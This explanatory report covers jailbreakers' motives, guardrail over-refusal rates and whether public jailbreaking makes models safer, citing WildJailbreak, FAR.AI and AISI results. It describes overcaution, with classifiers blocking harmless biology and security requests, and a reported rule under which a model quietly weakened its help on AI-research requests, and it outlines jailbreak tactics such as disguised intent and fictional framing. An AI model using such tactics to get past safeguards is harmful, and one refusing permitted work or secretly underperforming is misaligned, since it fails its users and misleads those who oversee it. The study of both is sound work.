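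More data doesn't by itself show why people jailbreak models. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) examined over two million real conversations from dedicated jailbreaking communities and general-purpose chatbots. They studied the complexity of people's jailbreaking strategies, which reveals something about effort and skill but not what people meant to do with the answers.

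### Hostile, commercial and political motives

Researchers who look for malicious jailbreakers have found them. *Say it's only fictional* (Molas and Lopes, 2024), a report for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, describes far-right users who jailbreak AI models to produce and spread hateful content. A novelist could honestly give the same excuse as in the title, that the content is only fictional.

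Commercial motives are most visible in research by security companies. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* describes a 2026 report by Open Measures, a firm that tracks threats across online platforms. Ryan Aliapoulios, who wrote the report, says jailbreaking has grown from a niche interest into an ecosystem in which each platform has its own role. People discover techniques on the message board 4chan, develop them together on Discord, and sell them on the messaging service Telegram. They also advertise on X, which often leads people to Discord, though Aliapoulios called this "more a subjective interpretation than a data one".

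Aliapoulios's account of Discord fits what Shen and colleagues found in 2023, when Discord members were already refining prompts together. But not everyone on a platform necessarily shares the motive of its most troubling users. A person may browse 4chan and join a Discord server without buying or selling anything. IT Brew notes that breaking a model's rules can be safe and legal, which makes the criminals harder to identify. Aliapoulios also said that his firm concentrates on fringe communities on fringe platforms, so its work reveals little about people who bypass refusals at home and post nothing.

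Other security firms report activity in similar places. Stevens's *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* covers July 2025 to July 2026 and mentions forums, the code-sharing site GitHub, Telegram channels and marketplace-like conversations. She writes that much of the earlier material was unverified and often didn't work. ZeroFox's *Flash Report* describes discussions and offers of "alleged" jailbreaks on criminal forums and Telegram in June 2026, including talk about Claude Fable 5 around its release. An offer is good evidence that the seller wants money, even if the jailbreak is fake, but the buyer's purpose is less certain. These firms also sell protection from threats, so they have a commercial interest in drawing attention to them.

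Some people have a political motive. Day, Jezierska and Woodgate (2026), in *Ignore All Previous Instructions*, argue that social media users who "jailbreak" bots run on language models are practising non-violent resistance to the manipulation of political debate. By Willison's definition this is closer to prompt injection, because the person sending the message isn't the bot's operator. Even so, it shows that an attacker may oppose whoever deployed a model without opposing its developer.

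### One prompt, three authors

Suppose someone posts a prompt that has the model play a retired swindler telling a young relative how he used to talk pensioners out of their savings. The model replies with a lively account of what he said on the phone and why his victims believed him.

A tester might post this prompt to show that the guardrail against fraud fails when the request is part of a story. A novelist might post it because other writers have complained about lifeless villains. A criminal might want the telephone script, and might share the prompt to gain standing on a forum or attract customers. The three posts could be identical, and a program like the one Shen and colleagues used would put them in the same cluster.

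People who copy a prompt may also have different motives from its author. If the novelist posts the prompt and 500 people copy it, a researcher who learned that the author was a novelist would still not know why those 500 people used it.

An observer has to look beyond the prompt. Four signs can help, though they are not equally reliable or equally easy to see.

| Sign | Tester | Novelist | Criminal | Who can usually see it |
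|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | "I'm testing the model" | "I'm writing a novel" | Either of these | The developer, if the user gives a reason |
| Content sought | A convincing fraud | A convincing fraud | A convincing fraud | The developer |
| Use of the output | Evidence in a report | A scene in a book | Calls to pensioners | Often only the user |
| Whether the finding is reported | Probably | Seldom, having little reason to | No | The developer |

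Jailbreakers can easily invent a reason for a request, and doing so is a recognised jailbreaking technique. Yu and colleagues sorted 448 jailbreak prompts from the internet into five categories, including "Disguised Intent", in which users claim, for example, to be doing research or only joking. In their experiment, some novices independently thought of claiming that the answer would protect somebody, and each of them got at least one detailed answer. Malicious users whom Cisco Talos observed usually just told the model that they were allowed to do what they were doing, and it complied.

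What people tell an interviewer or other forum members is somewhat better evidence of their motives than what they tell a model, because they aren't trying to get an answer out of the model at that moment. They may still want to look clever or harmless.

A dangerous request doesn't necessarily come from a dangerous person. Testers have to ask for something the model is supposed to refuse, so the most alarming requests are often the most useful for testing. Inie and colleagues' interviewees asked for drug recipes as a game, and Pliny does so to check that a jailbreak works. The content is better evidence of motive when it includes details that a test wouldn't need. If the user with the swindler story adds the name of a real pensioner and her bank, the claim to be writing a novel becomes much less plausible. Extra requests can also suggest a harmless motive, as when someone asks for a long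 erotic story and then six more chapters, probably because they want to read it.

**How someone uses the output** is the most informative sign of motive, because it distinguishes the three people who wrote the swindler prompt when the prompt itself doesn't. One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees saw no great problem with a chatbot saying something rude that only its user would see. He did see a problem when an attack affected other people, as when someone tricked a social media bot into insulting a third person.

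How a jailbreaker uses the model's output is the hardest sign of motive to observe, although the conversation itself sometimes provides evidence. Cisco Talos describes a model that objected to helping someone who ran denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it fails. The motive was fairly clear, but the tools for the attack already existed by then, so the evidence came too late to make the guardrail effective.

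Reporting a jailbreak to the developer is more convincing evidence of a person's motive than the reason they give. If the developer fixes the weakness, the jailbreak stops working, so someone who wanted to keep using it would have good reason not to report it. Bounties complicate this because a reporter may care only about the reward, but the report still helps the developer.

Failure to report a jailbreak to the developer reveals very little about a person's motive. OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes general jailbreaks, so someone who finds one may see no point in reporting it. Many early enthusiasts shared their discoveries on social media, where developers could read them. Someone who only wanted a song lyric may not realise there is anything to report.

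### Where interviews and posts disagree

Interviews give good evidence that people jailbreak models out of curiosity, concern about AI, or a desire for fun or recognition, and for professional reasons. Later accounts of Tagliabue's career and Melo's description of his work as fun fit this pattern, and the 2026 interviews add two more motives, technical interest and the wish to repair models. There is also enough evidence to conclude that some people jailbreak models to commit crimes, produce hateful propaganda or make money, although it comes mostly from investigators who were looking for such people.

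The evidence for other motives is weaker. The evidence that people object to guardrails on principle comes mainly from public statements by a few prominent people such as Pliny, and nobody knows how many users of their prompts share their views. Some users plausibly want sexual or fictional material, and the FlowGPT clusters are consistent with this, but keywords are weaker evidence of motive than users' own accounts. Interviewees in early 2023 mentioned pornographic output mainly as a possible source of harm. Few of them may have wanted it, or they may have preferred not to say so on a recorded video call with a researcher.

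Interviews and posts also give different impressions of the community. One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees thought it consisted of at most about a dozen active people on Twitter, who tossed ideas back and forth like improvising actors. Shen and colleagues counted 803 accounts over the following year, most of which posted a single jailbreak. Both descriptions can be right, because the interviewee was describing an inner circle in the first weeks, while the later count includes people who posted only once after the activity had spread. "Team effort" therefore describes the regular participants better than the many people who posted once.

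Researchers disagree most sharply about whether jailbreakers are malicious, and part of that disagreement comes from their choice of words. Inie and colleagues made harmlessness part of their definition of red teaming. Shen and colleagues call accounts that posted jailbreaks "malicious user accounts", though they did not investigate what those people intended. A student who posts a DAN prompt to make ChatGPT swear could therefore be a playful red teamer in Inie and colleagues' study and a malicious account in Shen and colleagues'. Yu and colleagues assume that an attacker has a malicious goal. This is a normal assumption when testing a defence, which has to withstand the worst user, but it is not a finding about the average user.

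### Why there are no percentages

None of these studies gives the share of jailbreakers who have each motive. Estimating it would require a representative sample of jailbreakers, and no list exists from which to draw one. Inie and colleagues started with the most visible people and followed their recommendations to others, which tends to lead to similar people. Collections of posts leave out people who copy a prompt without posting anything, and security firms search where they expect to find criminals.

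How common a motive appears also depends on whether one counts people, prompts or attempts. The 28 most persistent accounts in Shen and colleagues' data made up 3.5% of those that shared a jailbreak. At nine prompts each, they contributed roughly 250 prompts, about 18% of the collection. If they had an unusual motive, it would look rare in a count of people but fairly common in a count of prompts. A count of attempts would give yet another result, since one popular prompt may have thousands of users.

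Jailbreakers are also hard to categorize because one person can have several motives. An interviewee who found jailbreaking fun, worried about AI and wanted a job could belong to three categories. A survey could let people choose more than one, but the shares would then add up to more than 100% and wouldn't show how many jailbreakers were mainly security researchers. McCarthy may have exaggerated in saying that the reasons are too numerous to count, but the remark is a fair warning against tidy categories.

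Developers could study motives better than outside researchers by taking a random sample of users whose conversations contain an apparent attempt to get past a refusal, asking them anonymously what they wanted, and comparing the answers with the requests. Criminals would lie or not reply, and users might reasonably object to the company reading their conversations, but the survey would reach people who never post on a forum or give an interview. Developers could also check, without asking about motives, how many of those users had made a harmless request just before they tried to get past the guardrail.

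## How often guardrails block harmless requests

To count the people who try a jailbreak after a needless refusal, a developer first has to know which refusals are needless. Researchers can give a model harmless requests and count how many it refuses, or count refusals among the requests people make in ordinary use. In 2026, the first method gave a refusal rate of 36% for one of Anthropic's models, and the second gave 0.05% for another. The models differ, but the requests also covered different subjects, and refusal rates depend heavily on the subject.

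### Harmless requests that look harmful

XSTest, the first test set made to measure how often models refuse harmless requests, contains 250 handwritten safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. OR-Bench later extended the idea to 80,000 prompts. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models and found that those with stronger safety training tended to refuse harmless requests more often.

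*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, uses a second language model to label each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal. The over-refusal rate is the share of responses with either refusal label.

Current models no longer refuse many of the harmless prompts in XSTest. For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026, using prompts from ten public test sets. Depending on the model, 0.4% to 2.8% of the XSTest prompts were refused, compared with 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer set. Developers have known about XSTest since 2023, so a low refusal rate may show only that they have corrected the mistakes it tests for. A high rate on FalseReject is also hard to interpret, because its compilers decided which prompts were harmless,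 and a developer might disagree about some of them.

Jordan also recorded which guardrail caused each refusal. On the hardest part of OR-Bench, most of Claude Opus 5's refusals came from the safety classifier, so Anthropic couldn't have removed them by retraining the model.

General test sets reveal little about any one profession. Weidener and colleagues at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence wrote 141 prompts about designing proteins, which is part of developing new drugs. The prompts come in sets of three that request the same task for different proteins: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, and a toxin or a protein from an organism under especially tight controls. In May 2026 the researchers ran every prompt five times on each of 19 models. The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Overall, the models refused about a fifth of the attempts involving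 ordinary human proteins.

They also checked whether refusals followed the risk, using Youden's J, which here is the share of high-risk prompts that a model refuses minus the share of benign prompts that it refuses. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0, and a perfect score is 1. xAI's Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, although six models refused more often overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the high-risk prompts. This suggests that Anthropic had made the model refuse more harmless work with no benefit, at least on these prompts.

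This result has two limitations. First, Weidener and colleagues sorted the prompts by organism and toxin, not by purpose. A scientist who wants a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin may be developing a treatment, but refusing that scientist raises a model's score. Second, the prompts were plain requests without jailbreak attempts. When FAR.AI attacked a later Grok model, it found more universal jailbreaks than on any of the three rivals it tested, so a model can distinguish well between plain requests and still be easy to jailbreak.

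### Refusals in ordinary use

Test sets consist mostly of hard cases, which are rare in ordinary use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a better idea of how often models refuse everyday requests. It reports how three open-weight models responded to 100,000 English prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Beam refused 2.3% of them, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 4.3%. Some of these refusals were probably correct, because a few harmful prompts may have survived the filtering of the collection. Beam had been less likely than other models to answer harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but this made no visible difference in the WildChat sample because most people don't ask about those subjects.

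In 2025, Anthropic tested its Constitutional Classifiers on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai and found that they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 more conversations.

The successor, which Anthropic described in January 2026, works in two stages, which cut the extra computing to 3.5% of what the older generation had needed. A light check of the model's internal signals runs on every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier that uses more computing. Anthropic ran this system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000.

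The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the improvement in refusals. In a table comparing several versions, Anthropic reported that the older generation refused 0.073% of traffic, so the new system refused about 30% fewer requests. Two intermediate versions refused even fewer, 0.036% and 0.038%, but used at least eight times as much compute as the final one. Anthropic's main gains were therefore lower compute use and greater resistance to attack.

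All these classifiers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An average over all traffic includes millions of requests for recipes, emails and computer code that they have no reason to flag, so it doesn't show how often scientists are blocked. Anthropic found that the low-compute internal check, when used alone, flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

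### Complaints about Fable 5

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model in June with almost all biology requests blocked. It chose this over delaying the whole model by weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, by a pseudonymous tester, gives an idea of the effect. The tester took 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard academic test, with 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable 5's guardrails blocked 43 of them, or 36%, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

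| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection among giraffes. The classifier blocked every school biology question but let through a quarter of those on virology, a pattern that sampling error can't plausibly explain, even with only fifteen questions per subject. The overall 36% does depend on the choice of subjects.

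Professional evaluators ran into the same problem. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that requests fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's general index. Fable 5 refused about 35% of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Vals AI, another evaluator, found that it refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. When Vals AI counted those refusals as failures, Fable 5's overall score barely moved, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56%.

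Individual users complained too. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes a bug report by Mike Famulare, a disease modeller at the Gates Foundation. He wrote that the classifier switched to the older model at the start of essentially every session, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". Silicon Canals complained that Fable 5 couldn't explain what a prion is without handing the question to a weaker model. It also quoted Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, who called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Karpathy had joined Anthropic a month earlier, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate its mistakes.

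Security workers had similar experiences. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force team said that Fable 5 "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post, according to Androguider's *Cybersecurity Researchers Criticize Anthropic's Fable for Overly Strict Guardrails* (2026). This seems inconsistent with seconds0's test, in which all 15 computer security questions got through. The most likely explanation is that the classifier blocked practical work, such as reading code or a web page, but not textbook questions.

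In August, Anthropic retrained its biology classifier after rewriting the rules for what it should block and consulting experts on harmless uses. By the company's own tests, about 85% fewer biology requests now fall back to a weaker model, and questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework should mostly get through. Anthropic didn't publish how many fell back before, so outsiders can't calculate how many still do. Anthropic still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, and acknowledges that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology or drug development. By contrast, the cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic added after the Amazon report made false positives more common.

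### What OpenAI expects of Astra

In *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI said it expected its safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend". They may slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security, long tasks by AI agents, and work that appears unrelated to security. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky also face stricter refusals, so two people can send the same request and get different results.

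OpenAI reported that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tests cover attempts to get past the guardrails, so the figure doesn't show how often Astra refuses honest requests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that Astra is better than its predecessor both at handling unsafe requests and at avoiding unnecessary refusals, but gives no rate for unnecessary refusals. If the claim is true, OpenAI has avoided the trade-off reported in OR-Bench. Until OpenAI publishes a false-positive rate for security work, outsiders can't tell whether the improvement extends to the people the company warned.

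### One million requests

Even when a guardrail allows nearly every harmless request, most of the requests it blocks can be harmless. As a hypothetical example, suppose people send a chatbot 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 99 | About 5,000 |
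| Answered | 1 | About 994,900 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

The classifier blocks about 5,100 requests, and about 98% of them are harmless. It blocks nearly all of the harmful requests, but there are only a hundred of those, and there are so many harmless requests that even the small fraction it blocks is a much larger number.

Even if the false-positive rate fell to 0.05%, the classifier would wrongly block about 500 requests, and 83% of the requests it blocked would still be harmless. For half of the blocked requests to be harmful, the rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

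So a developer can truthfully say that its classifier leaves 99.5% of harmless requests alone, even when almost all the refusals that users compare on a forum were mistakes. The Register estimated that Claude had 18 to 30 million users and pointed out that if only one in a thousand were annoyed enough to complain, that would be at least 18,000 people.

The mistakes are also more common in some fields than in others. Suppose 10,000 of the million requests are about biology and all 5,000 mistakes occur there. The overall rate is still 0.5%, but half of the biology requests are blocked, while historians may doubt there is a problem. Something similar happened with Fable 5 in June.

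The classifier in the example may still be justified. It blocks about 50 harmless requests for each harmful one, and whether that is too many depends on what the harmful requests would have led to. Blocking 5,000 harmless requests would be clearly excessive if the 99 harmful ones would only have produced insulting limericks, but it could be acceptable if even one of them would have led to an attack on a hospital's computers. People accept medical screening for rare diseases for the same reason, even though most positive results are false alarms.

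The example also takes for granted that everyone agrees which 100 requests are harmful. Many complaints about guardrails are really about that.

### When the guardrail works as intended

One way to tell a mistake from a disputed rule is to ask whether the developer meant to block the request. Anthropic surely didn't mean to block Famulare's "hello!", and probably didn't mean to block Palmiotti's blog post, since its published policy allows people to study how malware works. A better classifier would remove these errors. Anthropic does mean to block a virologist's request for help with an experiment. The virologist may think the rule is foolish, but a more accurate classifier would only enforce it more reliably. The giraffe question falls somewhere in between, because Anthropic had nothing against it but knowingly chose a rule broad enough to block it.

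Under another of Fable 5's rules, the model would recognise requests about developing advanced language models and make its help less effective without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in a long technical document, but after an outcry it apologised and promised to make the restriction visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed this but thought it would be much better to drop the whole category of refusals. He objected to the restriction itself, so a classifier that made no mistakes would not satisfy him.

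The longest-running dispute of this kind concerns erotica. When a chatbot declines to write an explicit story for an adult novelist, it has understood the request correctly. A developer that prohibits erotica would not count the refusal as a false positive, even though the novelist has every such request refused.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has sided with the novelist in principle. In October 2025 he announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December. He wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which had made it less useful to many people without mental health problems (404 Media, *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary*). OpenAI was already under scrutiny over ChatGPT's effects on its users when he made the announcement (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*). Altman told critics of the decision that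 OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

OpenAI did not release the feature in December, then postponed it again without setting a date, saying that other improvements had priority. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again* quotes a statement in which a spokesperson said that OpenAI still believed in treating adults like adults, but that "getting the experience right will take more time". In late March 2026, the company shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), citing the Financial Times, attributes this to objections from staff, investors and advisors. OpenAI said that it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to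 Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). In early September, the plan still had no launch date and the restrictions on erotica remained in force, as Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported.

For almost a year, OpenAI enforced a rule that its chief executive had described as stricter than many adults needed. This supports the critics' claim that some guardrails exist for reasons other than serious harm, since investors' discomfort is not a danger to anyone. But Altman's announcement doesn't prove that the rule was wrong. OpenAI has to keep children out, and the systems it has been working on to estimate users' ages will produce new false positives by mistaking some adults for minors. Erotic conversations might also make lonely users more dependent on a chatbot, and OpenAI didn't propose to research this until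 five months after it announced the feature.

### Measuring overreach

People who call a guardrail excessive are claiming that the harm it prevents doesn't justify the harmless requests it blocks. Testing that claim would require knowing how much harm the guardrail prevents for each harmless request it blocks. This would have to be measured separately for each subject, because a single figure for a whole chatbot would combine requests about nerve agents with requests for love scenes.

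The number of harmless requests blocked is the easier part to measure. A developer could take a random sample of blocked requests in a field such as toxicology, remove anything that identifies the users, and have outside toxicologists judge them. People outside the company can't do this on their own because they see only their own refusals. They can instead run tests like those of seconds0 and of Weidener and colleagues, but these show only how a guardrail treats questions that the testers chose.

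The harm a guardrail prevents is much harder to estimate. Blocking a harmful request prevents nothing if the sender switches models or could never have carried out the plan. In the illustrative million requests, suppose 90 of the 99 people whose harmful requests the classifier blocked find help elsewhere. The guardrail has then stopped nine people and blocked more than 500 harmless requests for each of them. That could still be worthwhile for a subject such as engineered viruses, but it almost certainly isn't for the explanation of a software flaw that its maker fixed last year.

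The average can also mislead, because developers usually choose between a narrower guardrail and a wider one, rather than between a guardrail and none. They therefore need to know how much additional harm the wider one prevents. This is easier to measure, and a few examples already exist. Opus 4.7's result on the protein prompts suggests that its stricter refusals prevented no additional harm. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a classifier that helps reviewers find images of child sexual abuse. In early tests it flagged 48% fewer images but found the same number of abusive ones, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). Even on a subject where hardly anyone would call a guardrail excessive, nearly half of the earlier flags had led to no additional abusive images being found.

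Anthropic could publish the same comparison for biology. It says it verified that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use content, but it gives no figure. If the new version catches as much as the old one did, the additional 85% of fallbacks had no safety benefit beyond what a more precise classifier provides. Anthropic could reply that it didn't have the more precise classifier in June. It would then be fair to ask whether it should have built one before the launch, since the delay hurt biologists while everyone else got the model early.

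Any such calculation also has to subtract the harm guardrails do when they block people who are trying to prevent harm. A count of false positives would miss this, because it gives a serious refusal the same weight as a trivial one. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the site for sharing models. Hugging Face turned to Anthropic's models for help against the attack, but they refused. Hugging Face said this forced it to use an open-weight Chinese model instead, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*.

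## Whether public jailbreaking makes models safer

A guardrail can fail by blocking help for a company under attack, as Hugging Face found, or by letting the attacker through. Jailbreakers show how attackers get past guardrails, and many believe that doing so in public gets the weakness fixed. Pliny told VentureBeat in 2024 that red teaming, "when done responsibly", offers the best chance of finding harmful weaknesses and fixing them "before they get out of hand".

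Suppose a hobbyist finds a prompt that gets a chatbot to write malware. If she reports it to the developer, they can try to block it before anyone else learns of it. If she posts it on X, criminals can copy it immediately, but the developer's staff also read X, so the post may lead to the same fix. Posting therefore makes models safer only if it leads to fixes that a private report wouldn't have, or leads to them sooner, and the benefit outweighs the harm people do with the prompt before the fix.

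### Turning jailbreaks into training data

In *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model can learn from other people's jailbreaks. They drew on two public collections of real chatbot conversations, one of them WildChat. They kept about 16,850 messages that OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged and that got a harmful answer out of a model with light safety training. They read about 200 of these and identified 35 tactics, the tricks that people combine in a jailbreak. GPT-4 then searched all the prompts for these and new tactics. It found about 105,000 instances, which the researchers grouped into about 5,700 distinct tactics. The same method found only 510 distinct tactics in 666 jailbreak prompts from Shen and colleagues' collection.

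The researchers then had a language model rewrite plainly worded harmful requests, using two to seven of these tactics in each. They also added harmless requests, some worded like jailbreaks, so that a model would learn to judge a prompt by what the person wanted rather than how it sounded. The training set, WildJailbreak, contains 262,000 prompts with responses, and nearly half the prompts are harmless.

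To test WildJailbreak, the researchers trained two copies of a small Llama 2 model, one on general examples only and the other on the same examples plus 200,000 from WildJailbreak. Attacks built in the same way as the training data succeeded 71.0% of the time against the first copy and 1.7% against the second. That comparison overstates the benefit, because the second copy was trained on very similar attacks. The older DAN prompts are a fairer test, and their success rate fell from 66.0% to 14.0%. The added training barely increased refusals of harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, from 0.8% to 1.6%. When the researchers left the harmless examples out of the training, the model refused 54.4% of these requests.

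Another copy, trained on earlier public safety data that included DAN prompts, still complied with 27.3% of the DAN prompts in the test. Training on thousands of different tactics thus protected the model better against DAN than training on data that included it. This supports the idea that a developer needs many varied jailbreaks more than any particular one.

However, the people whose jailbreaks went into WildJailbreak had typed them into chatbots that kept a record, rather than reporting or posting them for this purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic have records of their own users' conversations and could search them for new tactics even if nobody posted a jailbreak. Public collections matter more to academics and small developers, who have no such records. Jiang and colleagues found that models trained on openly available data were clearly easier to jailbreak than those whose developers had private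 data.

Their work could also help attackers. The program that writes the training examples is itself a jailbreaking tool, and in their tests it got harmful answers from GPT-4 for 79.9% of the requests. They published the code along with the data, so anyone could use the program to attack a model. A developer had to spend time and money on retraining before the release made its model safer.

### The same public techniques against four models

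In July 2026, FAR.AI tested how well developers had dealt with jailbreaking techniques that were already public. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports hundreds of universal jailbreaks on two leading models and none on two others. The researchers took most of the techniques from research papers, code repositories and forums. A program combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and experts guided the assembly of 500 more.

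| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The costs are estimates for an attacker who uses FAR.AI's tools, so they measure effort, not what a criminal would charge. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure is a statistical lower limit, because a universal jailbreak for them may not exist. In cybersecurity alone, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost about $24 to find. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary, adds that a person could find the building blocks of some successful attacks in about fifteen minutes with a search engine.

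The cost of breaking the four models differed by a factor of more than a hundred, even though all four developers could have read the same papers and forums. A public jailbreak makes a model safer only if its developer acts on it, and xAI and Google evidently hadn't done enough.

The results don't show that Anthropic and OpenAI owe their success to public jailbreakers, either. Both companies also pay for private testing, and FAR.AI attributes the strongest guardrails to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences. Progress can also be uneven within one company. FAR.AI's experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four fields.

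Timm and colleagues rewrote the techniques before using them because they expected the original prompts to work less well. They explain that developers block widely circulated prompts, but the idea behind a prompt still works in new wording. They don't report testing this by directly comparing old and new wordings. Still, the rewritten attacks worked hundreds of times on Grok and Gemini, which suggests that blocking well-known prompts left much of the underlying weakness in place.

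### What a failed search proves

Shortly before FAR.AI's test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that later withstood FAR.AI's test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, reports that AISI examined the model in several rounds before its release and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. AISI often needed only hours to develop the jailbreaks, and they didn't seem to make the model any less capable. OpenAI had no obvious reason to make its own guardrails look weak.

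FAR.AI began testing a few days later and found nothing, but several differences between the tests could explain this. Before releasing the model, OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks that AISI had reported, so FAR.AI was attacking improved guardrails. AISI also had privileged access. Its testers could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, follow the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations, and see at once how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An ordinary attacker sees little more than a refusal and has to guess what caused it.

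FAR.AI also left out adaptive attacks, in which a program keeps changing a prompt based on how the model behaves. One excluded technique came from AISI, which announced it in February 2026 as a way to generate universal jailbreaks "against the best defended systems". A model can therefore pass FAR.AI's test and still be vulnerable to the methods the most capable attackers would use.

Tests of the previous model, GPT-5.5, show how hard it is to interpret a failed search. The Decoder reports that AISI developed a universal jailbreak for it in six hours, and that it worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated the guardrails several times, but AISI couldn't check the final version because of a configuration problem. FAR.AI later attacked GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness by then, or FAR.AI may have missed it.

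Random search can also miss rare jailbreaks. FAR.AI's techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Suppose one in every 1,000 combinations were a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. There would be about 100,000 of them, yet a random sample of 1,000 attacks would miss them all about 37% of the time. If the model were instead as weak as Gemini, where 18 of the 1,000 random attacks succeeded, a sample with no successes would turn up less than once in ten million tries. FAR.AI's failed search is therefore excellent evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol resists low-effort, well-known attacks better than Gemini does, but poor evidence that a skilled attacker with a few days to spare would fail.

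OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time to search for universal jailbreaks itself. With the best attack it found, the model at first solved 10.0% of the tasks in a hacking test, but it solved none after OpenAI strengthened the guardrails. OpenAI still thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and AISI expects further testing to find ones similar to those it reported.

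These repairs are the best evidence that reporting jailbreaks makes models safer, because OpenAI made them before the public could use the model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes how his team at AISI also found attacks on GPT-5 and on Anthropic's classifiers, reported them and helped the companies fix them. But invited experts did all this testing in private, so it doesn't support posting jailbreaks on social media. Such testing also depends on developers agreeing to let experts in. Hobbyists can test a released product without anyone's permission, which is useful if a developer would prefer not to know what its model can be made to do.

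### Jailbreaks for sale

Criminals have started to sell products based on jailbreaks. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes one that Cato CTRL, the research unit of the security company Cato Networks, found on a Russian-language forum. On 31 March 2026, someone using the name Trim posted a tutorial on six ways to get past the guardrails of Claude Opus. On 21 June, Trim returned with a tool that scans websites for security flaws using jailbroken Claude, an open-weight Chinese model called GLM-5, and 14 ordinary scanning programs. Trim promised a report on a website in under ten minutes and offered free access to the first 50 testers.

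Trim had paid a reseller on Telegram $4 for access to Claude, so a ban would have cost him very little. That is a reason not to rely on bans against people who do this for a living.

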